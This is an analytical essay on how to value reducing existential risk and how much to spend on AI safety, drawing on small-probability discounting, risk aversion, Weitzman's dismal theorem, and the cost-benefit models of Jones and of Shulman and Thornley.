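Carl Shulman argues that the risk of existential catastrophe may well approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters (quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry). In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that as people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they will pay more for safety, so risk can rise with development and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have suggested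 that pollution follows one.

Thorstad considers an earlier version of this model among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has doubts about it. In that version, consumption drives the risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

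Settling other planets would not reduce total existential risk by much either. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at about one in ten thousand this century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not protect against an AI system capable of taking over Earth.

For AI, the better argument is that the danger may come only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes such a danger from risks that recur every century. Either superintelligence is impossible, or humanity survives its arrival, or it doesn't. If humanity survives, a benign superintelligence might then deal with the other threats. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because the questions about AI are too large for his paper, so his model doesn't refute the version of the hypothesis that matters most to AI safety.

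That version still depends on many things being true. *Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, splits it into 18 premises. AI must be dangerous enough to threaten everyone, but people must be able to make it safe. Safe AI must then solve the other risks and keep them solved, and the long future that follows must be good. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 15%. At 80% each, it would be below 2%. Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for the premises and warns that some may be unnecessary, so these figures only illustrate how quickly doubts about individual premises reduce the probability of the whole argument. It thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable.

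Even a low credence in the hypothesis can leave V very large. If the hypothesis would mean a future of 10^16 lives, a 1% chance that it is true still gives 10^14 lives in expectation. Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can make reducing extinction risk astronomically valuable on many assumptions. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that a 0.01% chance of 10^52 future people is 10^48 people in expectation, so cutting the risk by one part in 10^20 would still be worth 10^28 lives. Thorstad replies that no single objection has to remove all the zeroes from the estimate, since several can each remove some.

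The argument again rests on a small chance of an enormous V, and a bound changes the result. With the trillion-life limit, a 1% credence in the good future is worth about 10^10 lives, more than the eight billion people now alive. A one-in-a-million credence is worth about a million lives, which is very few by comparison. Without a bound, V is enormous at either credence, but for someone with bounded utility it depends heavily on whether the time of perils is a serious possibility or a remote one.

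### How much the budget changes

These choices affect the safety budget only through V. The table below uses the two hypothetical curves from earlier, on which safety spending lowers a 10% baseline risk, and a value of $10 million per life. Every row except the last starts from Bostrom's billion people on Earth.

| How the future counts | V in lives | Best budget, curve A | Best budget, curve B |
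|---|---|---|---|
| Every life equally | 10^16 | $276 billion | $3.2 quadrillion |
| Utility limited at a trillion lives | 10^12 | $184 billion | $32 trillion |
| 1% extinction risk in each later century | 10^11 | $161 billion | $10 trillion |
| Discounting at 0.1% a year | 10^10 | $138 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 20% extinction risk in each later century | 5 × 10^9 | $131 billion | $2.2 trillion |
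| Discounting at 1% a year | 10^9 | $115 billion | $1 trillion |
| Only the people alive today | 8 × 10^9 | $136 billion | $2.8 trillion |

Someone who discounts at 1% a year and someone who counts every future life equally want budgets that differ by a factor of less than three if curve A is right, and by a factor of more than 3,000 if curve B is right.

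## May very small probabilities be ignored?

Capping or discounting V lowers the stakes but doesn't change the probabilities, and many people object to long shots because their probabilities are so low. They think a one-in-a-quadrillion chance shouldn't affect anyone's choices, however large the prize. Small-probability discounting formalises this view by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero and then maximising expected value as usual.

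### Three centuries of thresholds

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, proposed ignoring very small probabilities in 1714 as an answer to the St. Petersburg game. Very long runs of coin flips make the game's expected value infinite, so a player who ignores them can put a finite price on the game. Bernoulli didn't say how long a run has to be before it can be ignored. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects the thresholds that later writers chose. The last column of the table shows the game's value under each threshold if it pays 2^n lives.

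| Author | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has this chance of dying today, and sensible people ignore it | 13 lives |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A 47-year-old man's chance of dying today exceeds a 37-year-old's by this much, and nobody loses sleep over it | 17 lives |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row as impossible | 50 lives |

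Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that maximising expected value sometimes makes people almost certain to end up needlessly poor and close to death, like the person who accepts all the devil's trades. He thinks people may choose, within reason, the probability below which they ignore outcomes, though a threshold of ½ would be irrational. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to.

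Under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, a $5,000 gift with a 1 in 50 billion chance of preventing extinction is worthless, and so is wearing a seat belt on a single ten-mile drive. Monton's threshold is low enough to count the gift's chance of preventing extinction, but high enough to ignore the chance that Bostrom's mugger will keep his promise.

### Ignoring outcomes, tails or differences

The simplest version of the rule drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities. Tail discounting instead orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a small amount of probability from each end.

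Neither version lets critics of AI safety spending ignore a grant's small effect on the probability of extinction, which is usually what they want. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a grant lowers a 10% risk of extinction by one in ten million. Extinction and survival both remain far more likely than the threshold, and neither fits within an ignored tail of the distribution, so the grant keeps its full value of V × 10^-7.

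To make the grant worthless, a critic has to ignore the small chance that it makes a difference. There are three possible situations: humanity dies out whatever the funder does, it survives whatever the funder does, or it survives only because of the grant. The last has a probability of one in ten million, so a funder who ignores unlikely situations ignores the only one in which the grant matters. Kosonen calls ignoring unlikely situations "state discounting".

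Tail discounting can still reduce V by cutting off unlikely futures in which humanity settles space. Kosonen calculates whether AI safety spending could still do as much good as bed nets without those futures. She assumes that 11 billion people live 80-year lives on Earth, and that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. The same money would save about 2.5 lives through bed nets, so safety spending would match it only if there were at least 25 billion future lives to protect. Humanity would have to last about 265 years on average, which it would if the risk of extinction were no more than about 0.38% a year.

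### Three objections and the best replies

With any precise threshold, a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a chance counts at all. Under Monton's threshold, a chance slightly better than 1 in 2 quadrillion of saving enough people is better than saving a million for certain, while a chance slightly worse is worth nothing. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall. That makes the change less abrupt, but it doesn't help a donor decide. The thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 200 billion, and the odds for a small gift lie between them.

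A more technical problem is that the simplest rule depends on how people describe the outcomes. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) makes this point about threshold rules in general. Kosonen gives the example of dividing extinction by asteroid into extinction in this hour or the next. If a 10% risk of AI catastrophe is spread evenly over a century, each hour's share is about one in nine million. With a one-in-a-million threshold, someone who lists the hours separately would ignore the entire 10% risk.

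Tail discounting solves this problem because it ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small amount of probability at each end. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change their order or what is ignored. Grouping outcomes by how good they are doesn't solve the problem, because extinction on Monday and extinction on Tuesday differ slightly in value and would still count as separate outcomes.

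Philosophers including Yoaav Isaacs also object that ignoring small probabilities can mean choosing an option that is worse in some situations and better in none. The table adapts a case from Kosonen and gives survival times in billions of years.

| | 3% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space programme A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Space programme B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

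Programme A is plainly better, but the simplest rule ranks B higher if the threshold is set at an unrealistically high 2.5%. The rule drops A's 2% chance of five billion years and B's 1% chance of the same, and the remaining outcomes average 1.03 billion years for A and 1.04 billion for B. Tail discounting removes the best 2.5% of each programme's probability distribution, which leaves the two equal, and the discarded outcomes can then be used to break the tie in favour of A.

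Tail discounting has good replies to the last two objections, but it counts the grant in full. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either gives fanatical verdicts of its own or leads to preferences that go in circles, even if the threshold varies with the context. Tarsney describes a rule that does dismiss the grant. It compares two options percentile by percentile and ignores any advantage confined to a narrow enough range of percentiles. People who follow it prefer bed nets to any sufficiently small cut in extinction risk, but they also accept every trade in the circle that turns 1,001 saved lives into 1,000.

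### Ten thousand small grants

Suppose each of 10,000 grants of $1 million lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten million, so that together they lower it by one in a thousand. A funder who ignores any chance of making a difference below one in a million would ignore the effect of each grant considered separately, but not their combined effect.

Counting only people alive today, each grant saves 800 lives in expectation, compared with 200 if the money goes to bed nets. The funder treats the 800 as zero because each grant's chance of success is below the threshold, so it buys bed nets all 10,000 times and saves 2 million people. Funding all 10,000 grants would have saved 8 million in expectation. The funder would have approved them as a single package, because their combined chance of success, one in a thousand, is far above the threshold.

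The same thing happens with the earlier curve A, on which $6.9 billion halves the remaining risk. Someone who decides on spending $1 billion at a time stops at about $92 billion, because the next billion would lower the risk by less than one in a million. If they decide on $100 million at a time, they stop at about $69 billion. If they decide on $5,000 at a time, they never start, because the first $5,000 would lower the risk by only one in 20 million.

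Ignoring very small probabilities can also mean ignoring small risks of harm that add up to a large one. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible and each enjoys the excitement, but the bullet will probably hit someone. An AI company could similarly split a dangerous project into steps, each with a risk small enough to ignore.

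One response is to judge policies instead of single acts. Monton and Smith both say that a person should consider similar choices together, including future ones, and stop ignoring the risk if the total is large enough. Seat belts are a good example. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that people wear them to reduce the risk over a lifetime of driving, so wearing them is not evidence that people will make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

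A foundation that judged policies would fund all 10,000 grants. But 10,000 donors who could each afford one grant would fund none of them, even though the grants would do the same amount of good.

To avoid this, the donors would have to consider everyone's acts together. Kosonen's example is an asteroid that many defence systems could try to deflect. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but if enough operators try, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores its own tiny chance, none will try and the asteroid will hit.

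This also has odd results. An operator with a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting the asteroid should try if thousands of others have similar systems, but not if no one else does, even though their own chance is the same. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Leaving out future generations or distant strangers recreates the problem between them and us, but including everyone might leave hardly any probability small enough to ignore.

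Kosonen concludes that the rule of ignoring very small probabilities can't defeat the case for reducing extinction risk. If people should consider everyone's acts together, the combined chance is large enough to count. On her cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If they shouldn't, people who follow the rule would let the asteroid hit. The asteroid objection is less decisive, since every theory of tiny probabilities has some unpleasant result, and a defender of the rule might accept this one.

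It makes most sense for someone setting a budget to judge the programme as a whole. But a probability threshold then determines only whether the programme is worth considering. It gives no reason to stop at 10,000 grants instead of 9,000 or 20,000.

### Tarsney's alternative to a threshold

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes dropping both expected value and the threshold, and instead letting people choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because it offers the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

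On its own, this rule permits almost any choice. It lets someone prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the ten are slightly more likely to be saved. The rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value of the world and are very unsure what that total is.

The reason is the same as in Wilkinson's argument from an uncertain past. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of killing one. Success lifts the total to a given target if everything else falls short by up to two lives, and failure drops it below the target if everything else meets it with less than one life to spare. The first range is twice as wide, so if the uncertainty about everything else is spread smoothly enough, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

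In the table, someone is 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of their best guess. Each gamble has a 50% chance of killing one person and a smaller chance, p, of saving others.

| People saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favours it if p is above | Stochastic dominance requires it if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

The two rules almost agree about the modest gamble. For the long shot, stochastic dominance requires odds twelve times better than the other rule does, and people may choose either way when the odds fall between those two levels.

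Now suppose the choice is between saving s lives for certain and a chance p of an astronomical good. Dominance requires the long shot only if p is above roughly

s / (interquartile range),

where the interquartile range is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the probability for the value of everything else. If s is 10 and the range is a billion lives, the cutoff is about one in 100 million. Making the prize larger hardly changes it.

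This cutoff largely avoids the division problem, because splitting a programme reduces the sure good (s) and the odds (p) by the same factor. For a $5,000 gift, s is one life and p is 1 in 50 billion, so the range must be at least about 50 billion lives. For the $250 billion programme, s is 50 million lives and p is 1 in 1,000, which gives 50 billion again.

Tarsney thinks uncertainty about the size of the universe makes a range that wide plausible. If so, people who care about total value must make the gift, provided the future is valuable enough. They could still refuse to give up 100 lives for a 10^-30 cut in extinction risk, because they would have to accept that trade only if the range were about 10^32 lives.

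However, the rule may require too much. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, handing over a wallet worth one happy day becomes compulsory when the range reaches about 10^16 happy days, or 270 billion lives of a hundred years. That is only about five times the range the $5,000 gift needs, because the mugger asks for so little. Tarsney accepts that some gambles that look absurd may be required, and regards that as a discovery rather than an objection to the rule. But once a mugger's odds fall below the rule's cutoff, he can't make paying compulsory by promising more.

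### Can risk aversion count against preventing extinction?

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed another alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome and p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Someone with r(p) = p² values a 50% chance of saving ten people at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 lives. Each life still has the same value, but good outcomes count for less when they are uncertain.

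Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, argues that people who are averse to risk in this way may have reason to hasten extinction instead of preventing it, because survival could lead to a future full of suffering. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a vast happy future worth V, a 2% chance of a vast miserable one worth −V, and otherwise a modest future that, like extinction, counts as about zero. With a 10% risk of extinction, the happy future has a probability of 9% and the miserable one 1.8%. The expected value is 0.072V. But for the person who squares probabilities, the value is

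−V + 0.982² × V + 0.09² × V ≈ −0.028V.

Certain extinction, which has a value of zero, would be better. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would make things slightly worse, even though the happy future is five times as likely as the miserable one.

Pettigrew's argument depends heavily on the happy future being unlikely. If survival brought a 98% chance of the happy future and a 2% chance of the miserable one, the same person would value a small cut in extinction risk about 1.8 times as highly as an expected value maximiser would. The argument should therefore worry people who think V is enormous because of a small chance of a wonderful future, but it has much less force for those who expect survival to go well.

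It also assumes that safety work only makes survival more likely, but some of that work could make the future better if humanity survives. With the first set of numbers, shifting a one-in-a-million probability from the miserable future to a modest one is worth nearly twice as much to the risk-averse person as to an expected value maximiser. Risk aversion is then a reason to spend more on that kind of safety work.

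Another reply is that risk aversion fades over many independent choices. The person who squares probabilities would rather save four people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving ten. But over 1,000 such choices, always gambling would save about 5,000 people instead of 4,000, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving fewer, so even this person should prefer it as a policy. This reply is little help with extinction, because humanity has only one future and the result can't be averaged over many.

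Tarsney's result offers a better reply, because risk-weighted expected utility never favours a stochastically dominated option. If the happy future is five times as likely as the miserable one, and the value of everything else is uncertain over a smooth range about as wide as V, then cutting extinction risk dominates doing nothing, and the risk-averse person must support it. But if V is 10^16 lives, that range has to be about 200,000 times wider than the one that made the $5,000 gift compulsory. Someone who cares only about humanity's future has no such background uncertainty and can still reach Pettigrew's conclusion.

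## What does cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a policy costs with what people would pay for its benefits. Governments use it to decide on road safety rules and air pollution limits. Stakes can become unlimited in this approach too, although it looks well suited to AI risk because it needs neither a threshold for tiny probabilities nor a guess at how many people will ever live.

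### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption here means what people have to live on after subtracting climate damage.

He started with a utility function that economists commonly use. If C is consumption and η measures risk aversion, utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η). With η = 2, a common choice, this is −1/C, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C². Halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

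Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width. Terrible outcomes are then so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. In practice nobody knows the width, so it has to be estimated from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a different curve, called Student's t, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls off far more slowly.

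The table compares a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 to a Student's t curve with four degrees of freedom. The last two columns show the height of each curve multiplied by the value of an extra unit.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Product, bell curve | Product, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/148 of today's level | 22,000 | 0.03 | 58 |
| 1/22,000 | 485 million | 4 × 10^-14 | 53,000 |
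| 1/485 million | 2 × 10^17 | 10^-70 | 9 × 10^11 |

The expected value is the sum of these products over every possible outcome. The products soon vanish with the bell curve, but with Student's t they keep growing, so the total is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to give a finite total. Taken literally, this result, called the dismal theorem, means that society should give up almost everything it has today for one guaranteed unit of consumption later.

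It also brings back the ties that infinite stakes produce. A policy that shrinks the fat tail without removing it still has an expected utility of minus infinity, the same as doing nothing.

Weitzman finds that disasters matter more the less anyone knows about their probabilities, which is nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's conclusion that a charity's claims deserve less weight the rougher they are. Both can be right, because Karnofsky is writing about uncertainty over how much good an action does and Weitzman about uncertainty over how bad the world could get. A donor to AI safety faces both kinds of uncertainty, and the first is a reason to give less while the second is a reason to give more.

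Weitzman thought the theorem mattered more for some disasters than for others, depending on how far data and background knowledge limit the worst case. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put a small and fairly reliable number on the risk from asteroids. For climate change, he assumed a chance of roughly 5% of more than 10°C of warming and roughly 1% of more than 20°C. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, though his intuition in 2009 was that none was nearly as serious as climate change. Superintelligence has no past cases to learn from, so data and background knowledge do little to limit its worst case.

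### The cap that replaces infinity

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which often aren't met. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) pointed out that it needs particular assumptions about risk aversion as well as about uncertainty.

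In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck rejects the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption can rise without limit as consumption falls. If that value has a limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and fat tails may justify less spending than thin ones. Suppose one threat has a 1% chance of destroying 99.9% of consumption, and another has a 10% chance of destroying 90%. With no limit, an extra unit is worth 1,000,000 in the first disaster and 100 in the second. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 10,000 for the first threat and 10 for the second, so the first dominates. If the value can't exceed 100, the results are 1 and 10, so the second dominates.

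In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If the function is unreliable in extreme cases, the reassuring results Nordhaus gets from it are unreliable too. Weitzman also noted that a different way of combining heat damage with consumption implies that emissions should be cut much more deeply, even without uncertainty. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts the standard climate models, but it doesn't show that the infinite result is correct.

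Weitzman's original paper contained a cap, which he based on the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people pay to reduce mortality risk, expressed per death averted. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avert one death on average. Economists estimate this value from surveys, spending on bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

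Weitzman's cap, λ, is the corresponding figure for a catastrophe that ends civilisation, measured in multiples of consumption. With η = 2, setting λ at 100 implies that life ends when consumption falls to about 1% of today's level, and the calculation ignores anything worse. If a catastrophe has probability p, the share of consumption that society should be willing to pay to eliminate it is

pλ / (1 + pλ).

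| Cap (λ) | Worth paying to eliminate a 0.05% risk | Worth paying to eliminate a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% of consumption | 33% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 98% |

A cap of 100 roughly matches the usual figures for a human life. But Weitzman wanted λ to represent the value of something like civilisation, or even all life on Earth, which he thought would be far higher. He doubted that anyone could estimate λ to better than a factor of ten. In the table, a factor of ten can be the difference between a third of everything society consumes and five-sixths of it.

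So the cap removes the infinity but leaves the original disagreement about stakes. Someone who sets λ at 10,000 is claiming that civilisation is worth about a hundred times as much as the lives of the people in it, and there is no data in cost-benefit analysis to check that claim. The usual value of a statistical life, which economists have mostly used for AI, is based on some evidence, although that evidence comes from small risks to individuals.

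### Jones's model of AI safety spending

Jones begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

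Jones's second argument is the rough calculation mentioned earlier, in which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). To turn this upper limit into a budget, he needs to know what the money would achieve.

In the model, people have income y and spend x of it on safety. They choose x to make

u(y − x) + β × (1 − R(x)) × V

as large as possible. Here u(y − x) is the utility of what they have left to consume, R(x) is the remaining risk, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts that value by 1% a year. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

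s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. Jones measures the value of life in years of average consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. For a cautious first estimate, he assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The recommended spending is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

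In the full model, Jones uses a curve for R(x) that falls exponentially like curve A but levels off, because money can remove only part of the risk. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk, with the danger arriving in ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Unlimited spending could lower the risk to 0.5%, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%.

The model's best budget in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one input changes. Jones kept the same baseline in slides from August 2025.

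| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
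| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

As on curve A, more effective spending can mean a smaller budget. The best share of GDP to spend is lower if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. Counting a future generation triples the value of survival in the model but less than doubles the budget.

Jones uses a rough test of whether even the first dollar is worth spending. He multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to escape the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the budget should be zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls to 0.6 if either the spending is five times less effective or the removable risk is five times smaller.

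To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% and using a wide range of assumptions about how much of it spending can remove. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so it fell between those two levels less than 2% of the time. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

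### Do the baseline numbers add up?

The published budgets look too large for the accompanying risks. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The spending fails a simple cost-benefit test because it costs more than three times what it is worth, yet the model's optimal budget totals more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade.

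The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life at 180 times one year's consumption, so the calculation counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If both are measured in years of consumption, the best budget in the baseline case is zero. Far more than a third of the simulations with a risk of up to 2% would also give zero.

Large budgets can still be reasonable. With consistent units and the other baseline inputs unchanged, the same formula gives 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. These two risk estimates are AI researchers' median answers to different versions of a survey question about existential risk. Someone who accepts them can support spending on this scale, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% can't unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes.

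Jones's August slides describe $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, as easy to justify. The lives of 330 million Americans alone would justify that spending if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 33,000. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 1 in 90,000. But Jones set that curve by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve, which is weak evidence about the first $100 billion. The early money may well do better than the curve implies, and could do many times better if the cheapest and best projects come first.

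Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also questions the effectiveness figure. The rough calculation uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and implies spending about $1,000 per person. The full model implies about $14,000 per person, with an effectiveness of 0.275 at its best budget. Nobody has evidence that favours one effectiveness figure over the other.

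Lashkari thinks Covid-19 is a weak comparison because the pandemic's deaths and costs were both fairly clear, while it isn't clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would consist of. Climate change may be a better comparison, and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% on that. Lashkari also doubts the survey of AI researchers, whose answers may depend on how the questions were framed. Critics have complained that people already worried about existential risk paid for the survey and wrote the questions.

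Lashkari's most serious objection is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A delay might cost little money but postpone new medicines and faster growth, and safety spending, x, does not include those losses.

Jones studied those benefits in a 2024 model of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. People with low risk aversion would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone. With the higher risk aversion that Jones uses in the spending model, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, even the more risk-averse people would accept a risk of about 25%, since it makes no difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. A society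 that expected such medical advances would strongly prefer safety research that doesn't delay them.

### Enough reason in the lives of people today

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a specific set of projects is worth the money, rather than trying to find a perfect budget. The projects include vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole set to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

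Their estimate of the benefits goes like this:

1. The projects lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
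5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, go to Americans who are already alive. With figures Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The first step is the weakest. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and consider whether the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. This modest-sounding estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also assumes that spending reduces risk much more than it does on Jones's baseline curve, where $400 billion would lower the risk by less than a twentieth as much. The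 estimate still leaves some room for error, because on the cautious assumptions the projects break even if they lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

At most $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI portion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A reduction that small is easy to believe in a field that, by their estimate, received less than $100 million a year. The argument strongly supports spending several times that amount, but it doesn't justify spending Jones's trillions.

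These figures exclude the benefits to citizens of other countries. A project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails the test for the United States alone but could pass it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### What governments can ask of voters

People who care mainly about future generations might want governments to go much further. Shulman and Thornley describe how a government could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, even when the danger is very small, and build underground colonies with residents trained to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley warn against demanding sacrifices like these, which most voters would reject.

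They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best projects already pass that test and the remaining ones achieve much less. Curves A and B support this, since on both curves the budget that is best for people alive today removes more than 99.9% of the original 10% risk.

But the remaining risk isn't negligible to someone who believes in a future of 10^16 lives. On curve B, it is about 0.004%, or 360 billion lives in expectation, far more than the number of people now alive, so that person would have good reason to want the extra spending. Shulman and Thornley answer that people with this view should first persuade their fellow citizens. Some people would pay to protect future generations for moral reasons, and cost-benefit analysis can include those payments. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year,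 that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe. Concern for the distant future can therefore affect the budget, but only to the extent that living people have that concern.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

All these calculations assume that AI safety is the only large expense. In a 2015 paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, Pindyck and the economist Ian Martin showed that this can be a serious mistake, because it may be wrong to prevent all of several catastrophes even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost.

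Suppose three threats each have a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and eliminating any one costs 20% of consumption. Under Weitzman's formula with a cap of 100, eliminating one threat is worth about a third of consumption, so each project comfortably passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

| Threats eliminated | Consumption left | Remaining risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.5% | 98.50 |
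| 1 | 80% | 1.0% | 98.75 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.5% | 98.84 |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 98.50 |

The best choice is to eliminate any two of the three. Eliminating all three is no better than doing nothing, because the third project takes its 20% from people who are already much poorer. This hardly matters while governments spend a few billion dollars on AI safety, but it would matter a great deal if the right budget for AI is 15.8% of GDP, because similar reasoning about pandemics and nuclear war could easily produce two more budgets of that size.

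One project can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that the outbreak then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either project alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would lower it by only a quarter of a point. The same could happen in an AI safety programme if one project made dangerous systems rarer and another made them easier to contain.

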